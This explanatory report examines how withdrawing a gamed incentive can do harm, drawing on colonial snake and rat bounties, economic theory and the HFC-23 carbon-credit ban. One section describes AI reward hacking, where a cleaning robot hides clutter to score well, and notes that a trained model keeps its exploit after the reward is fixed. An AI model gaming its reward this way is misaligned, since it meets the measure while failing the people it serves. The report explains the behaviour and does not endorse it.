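# Harms caused by withdrawing a flawed incentive after agents have adapted to it

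## What it means to withdraw a flawed incentive

An incentive ties a reward or penalty to something measurable, such as rat tails delivered or exam answers marked correct. It is flawed if people can satisfy the measure without serving the purpose behind it. Once people, firms or AI models have learned to do that, whoever set the incentive usually wants to withdraw it, but withdrawing it can cause harm too. That harm ranges from little or none to more than the flaw was causing.

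The standard illustration is a story about Delhi under British rule. Vikas Mehrotra, who teaches finance at the University of Alberta, told a typical version on the American radio programme Freakonomics in 2012. In his account, the man in charge of Delhi thought the city had too many cobras and offered a bounty on them, so some residents began farming cobras. The administration received more skins than it expected and cancelled the bounty. The farmers now had snakes that nobody would pay for, so they released them, leaving Delhi with far more cobras than it had at the start.

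### A doubtful story and a documented one

The cobra story is probably untrue. Le Breton (2024), in *The Cobra Effect and the Colonial Gaze*, traces the term "cobra effect" to the German economist Horst Siebert's 2001 book of that name and finds little evidence for the story. Heissenberger (2013), in *Der Kobra-Effekt*, retells the anecdote that Siebert took up, which already includes the release of the snakes.

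The fullest check of the Delhi story is Friends of Snakes Society's *How a 19th-Century Colonial Rumour Became an Economics Lesson*, for which the Indian snake-rescue group searched newspapers and official papers from the period. The group advocates retiring the term "cobra effect", but it quotes its documents at length. They describe a real bounty far from Delhi. In 1872 the Madras Presidency, a province of British India, began paying two annas for every venomous snake killed. Claims rose from 74 snakes in March 1872 to 425,057 in March 1873, and the year's bill came to £15,728. In May 1873 the government restricted the reward to cobras and halved it.

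A newspaper that September reported an allegation that people had been breeding cobras for the money, but discounted it because the province had so much snake-filled scrub that there seemed no limit to what people could catch. In 1877 the Bombay government argued against higher rewards on the grounds that people might breed snakes, but it cited no case. Ten years later the Bombay Natural History Society told the same government that breeding in confinement was "highly improbable". Its secretary thought the rumour came from forest people who picked up snakes' eggs and kept them until they hatched, to see whether the young were venomous and so worth a reward. Sir Joseph Fayrer, a medical adviser to the India Office who strongly favoured bounties, wrote in 1891 that breeding would never pay because venomous snakes take so long to grow.

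The breeding part of the story is at least an old rumour, though the rumours concern Madras, Bombay and Bengal. But none of the period documents that the Society quotes mentions anyone releasing snakes, and the group found no record of a breeding operation or a prosecution. In The Week's *Cobra skin and rat tails* (2019), the economist Bibek Debroy called it a wonderful story but said he had seen nothing to support it. *The Cobra Effect Redesigned (Examples & Antidotes)*, on the blog Unintended Consequences, describes a search for original documents that found none, and concludes that the episode never happened. A few farmers could have released snakes without leaving any record, but the story cannot count as evidence that withdrawals backfire.

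Debroy added that a similar story about rats in Hanoi is true, and the evidence for it is much better. In the 1990s the historian Michael Vann opened a file on the destruction of animals in the French colonial archives at Aix-en-Provence. He told Franceschini, in *The Great Hanoi Rat Hunt*, that it held about a hundred identical forms listing the rats killed in two districts of Hanoi between April and July 1902. The daily count began in the hundreds, often ran between 7,000 and 14,000, and peaked above 20,000. The forms included no explanation. Vann told Gilbert (2018), in *Interview with Michael G. Vann*, that he spent about six years filling in the rest from memoirs, medical records and archives in Marseilles, Paris and Hanoi.

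French officials feared plague, and rats had colonised the city's new sewers. The officials offered a bounty of about a cent a rat and asked only for the tail, because they did not want thousands of carcasses. After about three months they noticed live rats without tails on the edge of the city. Investigators then found rat farms in suburban villages, and later a black market that brought in rats from all over Tonkin (northern Vietnam). Vann has proposed the term "rat effect" instead.

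There is good evidence that people in Hanoi cheated while the bounty was running, but little evidence of what happened once the payments stopped. In Saigoneer's *How Hanoi's Infectious Rats and Impish Locals Bamboozled the French in 1902*, Vann describes officials as furious that their money was "actually increasing the number of rats in Hanoi". He does not describe farmers opening their cages in any of these interviews, and even the date the payments ended is unclear. The last form in the Aix file, from July 1902, records no rats killed, but the Unintended Consequences post, which recommends Vann's scholarly article on the hunt, reports that the rate rose to four cents by 1904. Saigoneer's *The Great Hanoi Rat Massacre* describes the paper trail as disorganised and incomplete.

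The cobra story therefore contains two harms, and the Hanoi case supports only one of them. While the bounty ran, the administration paid for snakes that breeders had raised to collect it. After it ended, the breeders released the snakes they still had. Writers on perverse incentives mostly focus on the breeding, but the release had a different cause. Nobody would have let a cobra go while it was worth money, and even a government that fully understood the breeding could still have caused the release by cancelling the bounty. The rest of this report is about this second kind of harm, which comes from ending the payment.

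### Gaming, adaptation and two kinds of harm

Gaming means earning a reward in ways that do not serve its purpose. An exploit is a particular way of gaming, such as cutting off a rat's tail to collect a bounty and letting the rat go. Adaptation is broader and covers whatever people have built or learned because the incentive existed, such as cages and breeding stock, a smuggling route, a loan, a skill, or the expectation of being paid next month. Honest people adapt too. A man who gave up other work to hunt rats in the Hanoi sewers had adapted to the bounty, as had a farmer who bred rats in the suburbs, and both stood to lose when it ended.

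The age of an incentive matters because agents take time to adapt to it. The Unintended Consequences post suggests running a cobra bounty for a month and then stopping without notice. Cobras generally lay once a year and their eggs take 45 to 80 days to incubate, so nobody would have a stock of farmed snakes to release. This would work less well with rats, which can breed at six weeks old.

Withdrawal means ending an incentive, or changing it so that the adapted behaviour is no longer rewarded. The change can be small. If Hanoi had kept paying a cent per rat but required the whole carcass, the bounty would have continued, but it would have been withdrawn for the people who cut tails off live rats. The Madras order of 1873 was likewise a withdrawal for anyone who had made a living from vipers.

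The damage comes in two forms. Transition harm occurs because of the withdrawal and fades once people have readjusted. Residual harm continues after the withdrawal because the adaptation outlasts the incentive. In the cobra story, bites from the freed snakes would be transition harm if the snakes died after one bad season. If they settled in and bred, the harm from the permanent increase in Delhi's snakes would be residual.

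Harm that a flawed incentive caused can continue after the incentive ends, and it is easy to blame on the withdrawal. From 2007 Fort Benning, a US Army post in Georgia, paid hunters $40 for each wild pig's tail. Researchers who surveyed two areas of the post during the first months found that pig density had risen by between 23 and 130 per cent, and they suspected the food that hunters put out as bait. Freakonomics adds that a drought was ending and that the bait included leftovers from the army's cafeterias. The bounty ended after three years, having cost about $125,000. Some of the extra pigs presumably remained, but the bounty had produced them, so they do not count as harm caused by withdrawing it.

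### Worse than what?

Asking whether the withdrawal did harm can mean asking whether people ended up worse off than if the incentive had stayed in place, or worse off than if nobody had ever introduced it. The answers can differ. In a made-up example, a town has paid a bounty on cobras for several years, people have gamed it, and the town is deciding whether to stop. The table gives the number of snakebites from the day of the decision onward under three possible histories.

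| History of the bounty | First year | Each later year | Total over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never introduced | 100 | 100 | 500 |
| Introduced and kept | 130 | 130 | 650 |
| Introduced and withdrawn | 180 | 110 | 620 |

While the bounty is in place, there are 130 bites a year because farmed snakes escape. When it is withdrawn, the farmers release their snakes and bites rise for the first year. The number then settles at 110 a year, because some of the released snakes have established themselves in the wild.

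Withdrawing the bounty leads to more bites in total than keeping it for the first three years, but fewer from the fourth, when the running total is 510 against 520. Compared with never having had the bounty, the town has more bites every year, and the gap grows for as long as the extra ten bites a year continue. Those ten are the residual harm, and the other 70 extra bites in the first year are transition harm. Over five years, the town suffers 120 more bites than if it had never had a bounty, but 30 fewer than if it had kept the bounty, because the flaw would then have caused 150 extra bites.

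An official deciding whether to cancel the bounty should compare cancelling it with keeping it, because never having offered it is no longer an option. The comparison with never having offered it matters more to someone considering a bounty elsewhere. People who tell the cobra story tend to confuse the two comparisons. They say that Delhi ended up with more snakes than it started with, which is roughly a comparison with never having paid, and then treat the cancellation as the mistake. They don't ask whether Delhi would have done better to keep buying farmed cobras indefinitely.

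The loss of a flawed incentive's remaining benefits can also be confused with harm caused by adaptation. Suppose the bounty was badly gamed but still got some wild snakes killed, so that keeping it meant 80 bites a year, and suppose that withdrawing it returned the town to 100 without anyone releasing snakes. Withdrawal is then worse than keeping the bounty but no worse than never having had it. Adaptation did no damage, but the town lost the benefit of having those wild snakes killed. It needs a replacement incentive, meaning another reward or rule that provides the same benefit. The same problem arises in much larger schemes, such as the carbon credits that paid companies to destroy the waste gas HFC-23 and, as Freakonomics recounts, led them to produce more of it.

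### How a model is trained by reward

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes reinforcement learning in AI as trial and error in pursuit of a numerical reward. In the paper's example, a household robot learning to put away a mug earns positive reward for moving the mug closer to the sink and negative reward for breaking it. Over many attempts, the robot learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that collects as much reward as possible over the long run. Developers also use a version of this process on large language models, first training them on vast amounts of text from the internet and then using reinforcement learning to teach them skills such as mathematics and coding.

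AI researchers call gaming "reward hacking". For example, the owner of a cleaning robot may want a clean house with everything where it belongs. If the reward measures only how little clutter is visible, the robot may learn to push things under tables and into the wrong cupboards. Dharna and colleagues regard models trained by reinforcement learning as exceptionally prone to reward hacking.

Developers can respond to a flawed incentive by fine-tuning the model or rolling it back. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model, for instance with a corrected reward. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model at one stage of its training. A rollback replaces a deployed model with an earlier version, as OpenAI did in April 2025 when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT.

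A model adapts only in a limited sense. It stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Reinforcement learning adjusts these weights so that behaviour that earned more reward becomes more likely. The model has no loan to repay or stock of rats, and the comparison does not require it to want the reward or feel its loss.

A farmer outside Hanoi had a reason to stop cutting off rats' tails once the city stopped paying for them. A language model, however, typically receives no reward in ordinary use. It keeps using an exploit because training made that behaviour likely, so deleting the faulty reward from the training code does not change a model that has already learned from it. The developer has to fine-tune the model under a better reward or return to a checkpoint from before it learned the exploit.

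Checkpoints also let AI researchers produce all three rows of the table under controlled conditions, which no historian of Hanoi can do. From one saved copy, they can train one model with the flawed reward throughout, another with the reward corrected halfway, and a third that is never exposed to the flaw. Researchers have less control outside the laboratory. A rollback restores the old weights exactly, but it doesn't undo the adaptation of people who have built their work or habits around the newer model.

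## Economic theory of why removal can cost more than the flaw

In the made-up town, snakebites jumped when the cobra bounty ended because the farmers released their snakes. Most flawed incentives leave nothing so dangerous behind, but economists studying monopolies, taxi licences and planned economies have found several other ways that removing an incentive can do damage. Some of the damage falls on the public and some on people who took part in the scheme, and a slower withdrawal prevents only part of it.

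### When one flaw offsets another

In the standard theory of markets, an economy does as well as it can when a set of conditions all hold at once, including that every price equals the full cost of making one more unit. In 1956 Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster published the general theory of the second best, which showed that meeting one of these conditions is not necessarily an improvement if others fail. *Welfare Economics and Second-Best Theory*, an essay critical of the theory, states the general result that when two or more conditions fail, repairing one of them may not help, and breaking one that still holds could help.

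A polluting monopoly is the usual example. Suppose one factory makes all the paint in a region, and buyers will take Q tonnes a year at a price of 100 − Q per tonne. Each tonne costs 20 to make and does 50 of damage to a river, which the factory doesn't pay for. The factory earns most by making 40 tonnes and charging 60. This overcharging also limits the pollution, because people buy less paint. If the government breaks up the monopoly, competition drives the price down to 20 and output rises to 80 tonnes. The value of the paint to its buyers, minus the cost of making it and the damage to the river, goes from a net gain of 400 a year under the monopoly to a net loss of 800 under competition.

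The break-up reduces the net gain only if each tonne does more than 20 of damage to the river. If each tonne did 10 of damage, the break-up would raise the net gain from 2,000 to 2,400.

A flawed incentive, like the monopoly, can offset another flaw. A clinic that pays doctors per appointment gives them a reason to book unnecessary ones. If it also charges patients a fee that keeps some sick people away, ending the payment to doctors may leave the clinic with too few appointments instead of too many. This can happen even if nobody has adapted to the payment, and phasing it out over five years would only postpone the loss. To avoid the loss, the clinic has to address the patients' fee as well or give doctors a different incentive.

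Economists disagree about how useful the theory is in practice. Yew-Kwang Ng argued that when policymakers can reach neither the ideal outcome nor the second-best one, meeting the ideal conditions piecemeal is the best policy under quite general assumptions. Lipsey (2012), in *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory*, rejects that conclusion and argues that the effect of any one change depends on its context. In *Reflections on the general theory of second best at its golden jubilee* (2007), he had already objected that general rules for piecemeal improvement often rest on false assumptions and a few selected distortions. *Welfare Economics and Second-Best Theory*, by contrast, dismisses the whole theory as a blackboard exercise that cannot advance the analysis of real public issues.

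Lipsey's position supports keeping a flawed incentive no more than it supports removing one. Anyone who expects removal to backfire still has to name the other flaw and estimate its size, as in the river example.

### The licence buyer who never profited

*The Transitional Gains Trap* (Tullock, 1975) examines losses that fall on the people a scheme was meant to favour. It tries to explain why many government programmes designed to help an industry do not seem to be helping it. Tullock argues that the industry did gain when the programme began, but the price of entry has since absorbed the gain.

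Suppose a city caps the number of taxi licences, and each one lets its owner earn 10,000 a year more than the same work and money would earn elsewhere. If investors can get 5 per cent on other assets, and everyone expects the cap to last, a licence will sell for 10,000 ÷ 0.05, or 200,000. The drivers who received licences free when the cap began are each 200,000 richer. A driver who arrives later and borrows 200,000 at 5 per cent to buy a licence pays 10,000 a year in interest, and so takes home no more than the same work would earn elsewhere.

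If the city then abolishes the cap, the licence becomes worthless, but the late buyer still owes 200,000. That buyer never profited from the restriction, and those who did may have sold their licences years ago. Kay (2004) writes in *Nobody wins when there are too few taxis* that a New York owner-driver who started after the Second World War and retired in the 1990s could have lived in retirement on the rise in the licence's value alone.

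The late buyer's ruin is a transition harm, but it doesn't mean that repeal makes the city poorer. As Kay points out, the value of the licence measures how much worse off the passengers are. Repeal returns that money to them through lower fares and lets them make journeys that were previously too expensive. The city's net losses are limited to things like bankruptcies, defaults and the cost of the political fight. That fight may be fierce, and Law & Liberty's *The Transitional Gains Trap* notes that many of the owners who would resist repeal never lobbied for the scheme. Tullock's case is therefore better evidence that bad schemes are hard to end than that ending them does more harm than good. His advice was to avoid creating them, and AdamSmithWorks' *Avoid Traps with Adam Smith and Gordon Tullock* (2023) quotes his closing remark that "our predecessors have made bad mistakes and we are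 stuck with them".

The harm from a withdrawal also depends on how unexpected it is. The price of 200,000 assumes that buyers see no risk of repeal. If they instead put the chance at 5 per cent a year, they need a return of 10 per cent, and the licence sells for 100,000. Repeal then costs the late buyer half as much, and until it happens the buyer earns a higher return than other investors as compensation for the risk.

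The gains from a scheme can disappear even if it issues no licence that anyone can sell. Tullock (1986), in *Transitional Gains and Transfers*, considers a proposal to share out Alaska's oil revenue in cash among its residents. Because Americans can move to Alaska freely, he expected newcomers to shrink each payment and push down wages until living there was no more attractive than living in Seattle. The established residents would have gained most in the early days. If the state had later stopped the payments, the newcomers would have been left in a place they had moved to for the money.

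He also describes a case, which he thinks is nearly unique, in which ending a scheme creates gains. Early graduates of South Carolina's state university profited because degrees were scarce, but the advantage disappeared as more people enrolled. Closing the university would have hurt the students attending at the time, but existing graduates would have slowly benefited as deaths and retirements made their degrees scarce again.

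### Why behaviour outlasts the payment

People often keep doing what an incentive taught them to do after it is withdrawn. Economists call this hysteresis, the persistence of an effect after its cause has ended. Avinash Dixit's *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty* (1989) explains it through sunk costs, which nobody can recover, without assuming habit or stubbornness.

A hypothetical kiln costs 10 a year to run, 40 to build and 20 to dismantle, all per unit of yearly output, and the interest rate is 5 per cent. A firm certain that the price of its output would never change would build only at a price above 12, which covers the running cost plus 2 a year in interest on the building cost. Once the kiln existed, the firm would close it only at a price below 9, because keeping it open delays the dismantling bill and saves 1 a year in interest. Between 9 and 12, firms keep existing kilns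 but don't build new ones.

Dixit showed that uncertainty about future prices pushes these two thresholds further apart. A firm considering building can wait to see whether the price holds up, and one considering closing can also wait, since it would have to pay the building cost again if the price recovered. The gap was significant in his numerical solutions even when sunk costs were small.

Now suppose the market price is 9.50 and the government adds a subsidy of 5, which is enough to persuade firms to build kilns. When the subsidy ends, the price they receive returns to 9.50. Firms keep running their kilns, although none would have built one at that price. If the kilns pollute, the pollution after repeal is residual harm. This pollution makes repeal less useful than the government may have hoped, but not harmful, because the kilns would have polluted under the subsidy too.

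In Dixit's setting, withdrawing an incentive can itself still do damage, particularly if there is a gap before a replacement starts. Suppose the kilns do something useful, and the payment drops to 6 for a year and then settles at 11. Firms that close during that year will not rebuild at 11, though they would have stayed open if the payment had gone straight to 11. Withdrawal can also harm the neighbours, who are left with the cleanup if firms abandon their kilns to avoid paying to dismantle them. The cobra farmer in the story faces the same choice, since opening the cages is cheaper than disposing of the snakes safely.

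How long people expect a change to last affects whether they abandon old behaviour. *Sunk-Cost Hysteresis*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, extends the theory to a wide range of assumptions about uncertainty. In its model, the gap between the entry and exit thresholds tends to widen as sunk costs rise, but well-entrenched firms are more likely to leave when shocks are more persistent. A repeal that firms believe is final should therefore end more of the old behaviour than a suspension they expect the government to reverse.

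### Half a reform

Removing part of a flawed system can be worse than removing all of it or none. *The Transition to a Market Economy* (Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny, 1992) models reforms like those the Soviet Union began in 1988 and China had begun earlier. In the model, producers may sell to private firms at whatever price they can get, but may charge state firms only the official price.

Suppose a tonne of steel is worth 12 to a state tractor factory and 8 to a private workshop, and the official price is 5. Under full central planning, the planners can send the steel to the tractor factory. Under a full market, the factory can outbid the workshop by offering 9. In the half-reformed system, the factory can offer only 5, so the steelworks sells to the workshop for 7. Each tonne diverted costs the economy 4. The steelworks is responding sensibly to prices, and the loss occurs because the workshop's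 price is free while the factory's is fixed.

Murphy and colleagues use the model to explain why coordination between Soviet producers broke down, why the state increased its policing of delivery quotas and banned trading cooperatives, and why partial reform failed in Russia but worked in China. In the steel example, the harm disappears if the state can make the steelworks deliver the factory's full quota and lets the steelworks sell only the surplus freely. Partial reform may therefore work well if someone can still enforce the part of the old system that remains.

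The same thing can happen when an official closes one exploit and leaves another open. If Hanoi had required whole carcasses, for example, some tail-cutters might have started farming rats, which would still have paid. Murphy and colleagues give a reason to expect such a shift when people can switch easily and the remaining exploit pays well. Otherwise, closing one exploit may simply reduce gaming.

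### Choosing the pace

A government can reduce the transition harm from withdrawing an incentive by doing it in stages, if larger steps cause disproportionately more harm. As an illustration, let S be the stock of adaptations, such as machines or jobs that exist only because of the incentive, and suppose the government removes it in N equal steps, one a year. Assume that the harm from each step rises with the square of its size, so that removing twice as much at once does four times the damage. Each step then causes k(S/N)² of transition harm, where k sets the scale, and all N steps together cause kS²/N, which falls as N rises.

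Going slowly has a cost, because the adaptations that remain go on doing the harm that the flaw always did. Call this f per unit per year. The share of the stock left after the first step is (N−1)/N, then (N−2)/N, and so on down to zero. Adding up these years gives fS(N−1)/2. The total harm is therefore

kS²/N + fS(N−1)/2.

The first row of the table uses k = 1, S = 10 and f = 2. Each other row changes one assumption.

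| Assumption | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm rises with the square of each step | 100 | 60 | 53.3 | 55 |
| Harm is proportional to the amount removed, at 10 per unit | 100 | 110 | 120 | 130 |
| The flaw is ten times as severe (f = 20) | 100 | 150 | 233.3 | 325 |
| Four new units appear after every step except the last | 100 | 112 | 136 | 163 |

Withdrawing the incentive in three steps is best in the first row, though four steps are nearly as good. Withdrawing it all at once is best in all the other rows. Gradual withdrawal helps only if large steps do disproportionate damage. That is plausible for jobs, since a town may find work for ten dismissed weavers in a month but not for a thousand. It is less plausible for released snakes, if each does the same harm however many others are loose. In that case, releasing them gradually doesn't reduce the harm they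 do, and it prolongs the flaw.

Removing the incentive in two steps is better than removing it in one only if its severity, f, is less than kS, which is 10 here. A very harmful incentive should therefore be removed in one step, even when the shock is painful. An incentive that is still partly in force may attract new people and so increase the stock. In the last row, this means the two steps have to remove 14 units in total instead of 10.

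The calculation leaves out residual harm, which may be the same at any pace. It also assumes that officials know k and f, which they rarely do. According to an article in the IMF's magazine (IMF 2004), governments should reform step by step instead of trusting a comprehensive blueprint, because nobody can predict what a large reform will do. That is a good reason for a small first step if officials can observe its effects before taking the next one, but a weaker reason if the harm takes years to show.

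The experience of the former socialist countries does not settle whether gradual or rapid reform does less harm. Cornia and Popov report in *Transition and Institutions* that all of them except China and Vietnam went through severe recessions at the start of the transition. Output fell by 20 to 30 per cent over three or four years in eastern and central Europe. In most of the former Soviet republics it fell for seven years in a row, to less than half its earlier level. China reformed gradually, but Poland, which freed most of its prices at the start of 1990, had the best record in Europe, and its output stopped falling in 1992. These countries also differed in what they produced and how well their governments functioned, so pace is only one possible explanation for their different results.

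Governments can also weaken an incentive immediately and keep part of it, rather than keep all of it for longer. Kaplow (2003) argues in *Transition Policy* that this is often the better way to soften a reform. For example, the last part of a tax increase usually does the least good because the rate is already close to its best level. If the benefit of each further increase falls in a straight line to zero, going 90 per cent of the way at once loses only 1 per cent of the total benefit. A delay that gives existing investors 10 per cent protection loses roughly 10 per cent of it. This reasoning does not apply if the remaining part of the incentive causes the kind of diversion that Murphy and colleagues describe.

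### The rush before the deadline

In *The Wealth of Nations*, Adam Smith wanted governments to remove long-standing protection from foreign competition "slowly, gradually, and after a very long warning". AdamSmithWorks explains that he thought dismissed workers could find jobs in growing trades, but owners of warehouses and specialised equipment could not easily convert them to other uses. Warning gives these owners time to wear out their existing assets and stop replacing them.

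A delay also gives new investors time to enter. Kaplow points out that if the delay covers new investments as well as old ones, investors may speed up their plans to qualify for the old terms. The incentive to rush is strongest when anything built before the deadline keeps those terms afterwards, as in Northern Ireland's renewable heat scheme. In the invented example, if an announcement raised the stock from 10 units to 14 before a one-step withdrawal, the transition harm would rise from 100 to 196.

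Whether advance warning of a scheme's end does more good than harm depends largely on who can still join. A government can close the scheme to newcomers on the day it announces the end and give only existing participants time to adjust. That stops new entrants from rushing in, though existing participants may still expand if the rules let them. But officials must keep the plan secret until the announcement, which is difficult if the change needs a long public debate.

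### Whether to compensate the losers

Louis Kaplow, a legal scholar at Harvard, became the best-known critic of the seemingly obvious view that the late buyer of a taxi licence should be compensated. *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions* (Kaplow, 1986) argued that the risk of a change in government policy resembles other business risks, which societies usually leave to the market. Leaving this risk to the market therefore seemed more efficient than government relief.

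Kaplow's later article uses floods as an example. People who bear their own flood losses build less on flood-prone land. If the government promises to cover half of any loss, they ignore that half when deciding what to build and build too much. Private insurance need not have this effect, because an insurer can charge more for a larger building on riskier ground. Kaplow applies the same reasoning to a product that might turn out to be dangerous. A manufacturer that expects no compensation for a future ban has a reason to make less of the product and to investigate the danger.

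The taxi licence shows how compensation could encourage the next bad scheme. With a 5 per cent yearly chance of repeal, a licence sold for 100,000. If everyone expects the city to pay owners 200,000 when it repeals the cap, the risk disappears and the price returns to 200,000. Anyone lobbying for a new cap then stands to gain twice as much. Kaplow argues more generally that a norm of protecting special interests when their privileges end increases their incentive to seek privileges. By the same reasoning, a rat farmer who expects the city to buy unsold rats will breed more.

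Supporters of compensation reply that without it the repeal may never happen. Owners who paid a lot for their licences will fight to keep the cap, and a payment can reduce their resistance, as the American government's buyout of tobacco quotas was meant to do. Passengers may well be better off paying for a compensated repeal than having no repeal. Kaplow accepts that relief can buy off opposition, but suspects that the money will go to politically influential losers whether the reform is good or bad.

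Compensation might also restrain governments that abuse their power or ignore the costs they impose. Kaplow takes the danger of abuse seriously, especially where officials single out a few people. He finds the argument about ignored costs incomplete, because a government that doesn't bear the costs of its decisions doesn't usually receive the benefits either. There is a little evidence that having to pay restrains governments. Kaplow cites a 1979 study by Cordes and Weisbrod, which found that federal highway money tended to shift towards states with weaker compensation requirements.

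Another objection is that some changes are worth less once people have obeyed the old rule, as Shavell (2008) argues in *On Optimal Legal Change, Past Behavior, and Grandfathering*. Suppose a factory's old filter already removes 90 of its 100 tonnes of soot, a new type costing 1,000 removes 95, and each tonne causes 20 in damage. A new factory should install the new filter, which would prevent 1,900 in damage. The existing factory should keep its old one, because replacing it would prevent only another 100. Shavell concludes that rules should be more stable than they would be if lawmakers ignored past behaviour, and that grandfathering, which lets existing participants keep the old terms, is sometimes right.

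His argument supports protecting people whose adaptation served the purpose of the rule. The factory's old filter removes soot, but breeding rats for their tails did nothing for public health. Officials therefore have a principled reason to treat honest participants more generously than people who gamed the scheme, if they can tell the two groups apart.

Kaplow has also said that readers took his 1986 article too far, partly because of his own "excessive exuberance or carelessness". His case against relief assumes that the reform is a good one and that people know in advance how the government will treat them. It is strongest for large companies with many shareholders, which can spread the risk, and for schemes that governments repeatedly introduce and repeal. It is much weaker for an individual who put borrowed money into one licence. Kaplow acknowledges that individuals often underestimate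 such risks. He would rather make them buy properly priced insurance than have the government compensate them, but few taxi drivers have been able to insure against a change in licensing law.

If a government helps the losers from a reform, Kaplow prefers money to grandfathering where the old activity is harmful, because a manufacturer that has been paid can stop making the dangerous product, while an exempted one carries on. An exemption can even leave existing manufacturers better off than before the reform, since a ban that applies only to newcomers protects them from competition. If they can sell the exemption along with the business, later buyers will pay for it, and abolishing it will ruin them just as abolishing the cap ruined the late buyer of the taxi licence.

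## Histories of schemes that were repealed

Economic theory explains how ending an incentive could do harm, but the amount of harm depends on the details of each scheme. Four withdrawals are well documented: Europe's ban on carbon credits for destroying the gas HFC-23, Northern Ireland's cuts to its boiler subsidy, New Zealand's removal of farm support, and the American buyout of tobacco quotas. Chemical companies gamed the carbon credits, and some boiler owners gamed the subsidy. The farm schemes were less scandalous, but they rewarded people for keeping more sheep or owning a quota whether or not this helped farming.

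### Carbon credits for destroying HFC-23

HFC-23 is a by-product of making HCFC-22, a refrigerant that is also a raw material for non-stick coatings. Over a century, a tonne of HFC-23 warms the climate about as much as 14,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Factories can cheaply burn the gas instead of releasing it. *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects* (Munnings, Leard and Bento, 2016) estimates the cost at about $13.6 million for the equipment and $35,000 a year to run it.

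From 2006, factories in developing countries could earn credits under the United Nations' Clean Development Mechanism for destroying HFC-23, a greenhouse gas. Each credit stood for one tonne of carbon dioxide kept out of the air. Governments and companies in richer countries bought credits to count towards their own emissions targets. The scheme used an older estimate of the gas's warming effect, so destroying a tonne earned 11,700 credits. Nineteen projects joined, including 11 in China and five in India.

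Paying factories to destroy HFC-23 gave them a reason to make more of it. A factory that produces 10,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 a year might generate 140 tonnes of HFC-23 (1.4 per cent) if it runs the process carefully, and would earn 1.64 million credits for destroying it. If it lets the proportion rise to 3 per cent, it has 300 tonnes to destroy and earns 3.51 million credits. At €12 a credit, roughly the average price in the early years, the wasteful process brings in €22 million more a year.

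The factory burns the extra 160 tonnes, so they never reach the air. The damage comes from the extra credits, because whoever buys them may emit more carbon dioxide in return for a reduction that never took place.

The chemical company DuPont had warned the scheme's methodology panel about this in 2004, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *Unchecked* (2024). The agency is a campaign group, but much of its account rests on company reports and the scheme's documents. In 2007 the legal scholar Michael Wara calculated that the HFC-23 credits would be worth €4.7 billion by 2012, although destroying the gas would cost about €100 million. Gujarat Fluorochemicals, India's largest maker of HCFC-22, reported about $187 million from credits in the 2012 financial year and $15.5 million from selling refrigerant.

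Monitoring reports from the factories suggested that some were gaming the scheme. Many produced exactly as much HCFC-22 and HFC-23 as the rules would credit. Two produced less HFC-23 per tonne of HCFC-22 when they could not earn credits and more when they could again. Another stopped making HCFC-22 until it became eligible for more credits. The methodology panel investigated and confirmed that its rules could overstate what factories would have emitted without the scheme. In November 2011 the scheme cut the maximum amount of HFC-23 it would credit from 3 per cent of HCFC-22 output to 1 per cent.

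The European Union, the largest buyer of HFC-23 credits, had already voted in January 2011 to ban them from its emissions trading system from April 2013. New Zealand, Australia, Canada and California followed, and the price of credits collapsed. Many of the projects were also reaching the end of the period for which the scheme had agreed to credit them. Of the 12 that Munnings and colleagues studied, seven did so between June and December 2013.

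The companies had installed incinerators to destroy the gas and had come to rely on the income. Gujarat Fluorochemicals had spent some of its profits on a chemical complex that included a new HCFC-22 plant. When the price fell, many companies threatened to switch off their incinerators and release the gas.

### Did ending the credits raise emissions?

Scientists can estimate worldwide emissions of HFC-23 without relying on company reports, because the gas stays in the atmosphere for more than two centuries and monitoring stations measure how fast it accumulates. In *Increase in global emissions of HFC-23 despite near-total expected reductions*, Stanley, Say and colleagues (2020) used measurements from five remote stations to estimate that emissions fell from 13,300 tonnes in 2006 to 9,600 in 2009, then rose to 14,500 in 2014, the year in which destruction reported under the scheme fell to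 zero.

The end of the credits explains only part of the rise in emissions, which began after 2009, while factories were still earning credits and destroying more gas each year. Reported destruction peaked in 2011. Production of HCFC-22 was also growing, and some of the new factories had no incinerators. Stanley and colleagues attribute the growth in emissions between 2012 and 2014 both to new factories that released at least some of their gas and to older ones that switched off some of their incinerators.

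Their figures allow a rough comparison of what happened in 2014 with two alternatives.

| Destruction in developing countries | Worldwide emissions in 2014 (tonnes) |
|---|---|
| Continued at its 2011 peak | 11,800 |
| What actually happened | 14,500 |
| None at all | 20,800 |

If factories had kept destroying as much HFC-23 as they did in 2011, emissions would still have risen by 2,200 tonnes between 2009 and 2014. The loss of destruction therefore added roughly the other 2,700 tonnes of the rise in 2014, equivalent to about 34 million tonnes of carbon dioxide using Stanley and colleagues' conversion. This estimate could be very inaccurate, because the two alternatives in the table depend on reported production and on assumptions about how much HFC-23 each factory makes.

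Emissions in 2014 were still 6,300 tonnes lower than if nobody in the developing countries had destroyed any gas. Some incinerators apparently kept running after the credits stopped. Ending the credits therefore seems to have been worse for the climate than keeping them, at least in 2014, but emissions may still have been lower than if the scheme had never existed. The second comparison is less certain because the credits may have encouraged companies to make more HCFC-22.

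India provides the most direct evidence that the withdrawal did harm. Its projects stopped earning credits at the end of 2013, and for almost the next three years factories could legally release HFC-23. Measurements from aircraft in the summer of 2016 suggested that factories making a substantial share of India's HCFC-22 were doing so. In October 2016 the government ordered all HCFC-22 producers to burn their HFC-23.

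The harm in India came mainly from losing the useful gas incineration that the credits had paid for. Factories released new gas that they would previously have burned, whereas the farmers in the cobra story released a stockpile they had built up by gaming the scheme. A rule requiring the factories to run the incinerators they already owned could have prevented this, and India introduced one almost three years late.

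### Was the scheme sound on average?

Munnings and colleagues argue that critics exaggerated the flaw. They compared two errors in 12 projects in China and Mexico between 2006 and 2013. The scheme sometimes issued credits for reductions that had not happened, as when a factory made extra gas to destroy. But some of its rules were cautious, so factories sometimes prevented emissions without receiving credit. They found that these errors probably came close to cancelling out, leaving the projects with little effect on total emissions once buyers had used the credits.

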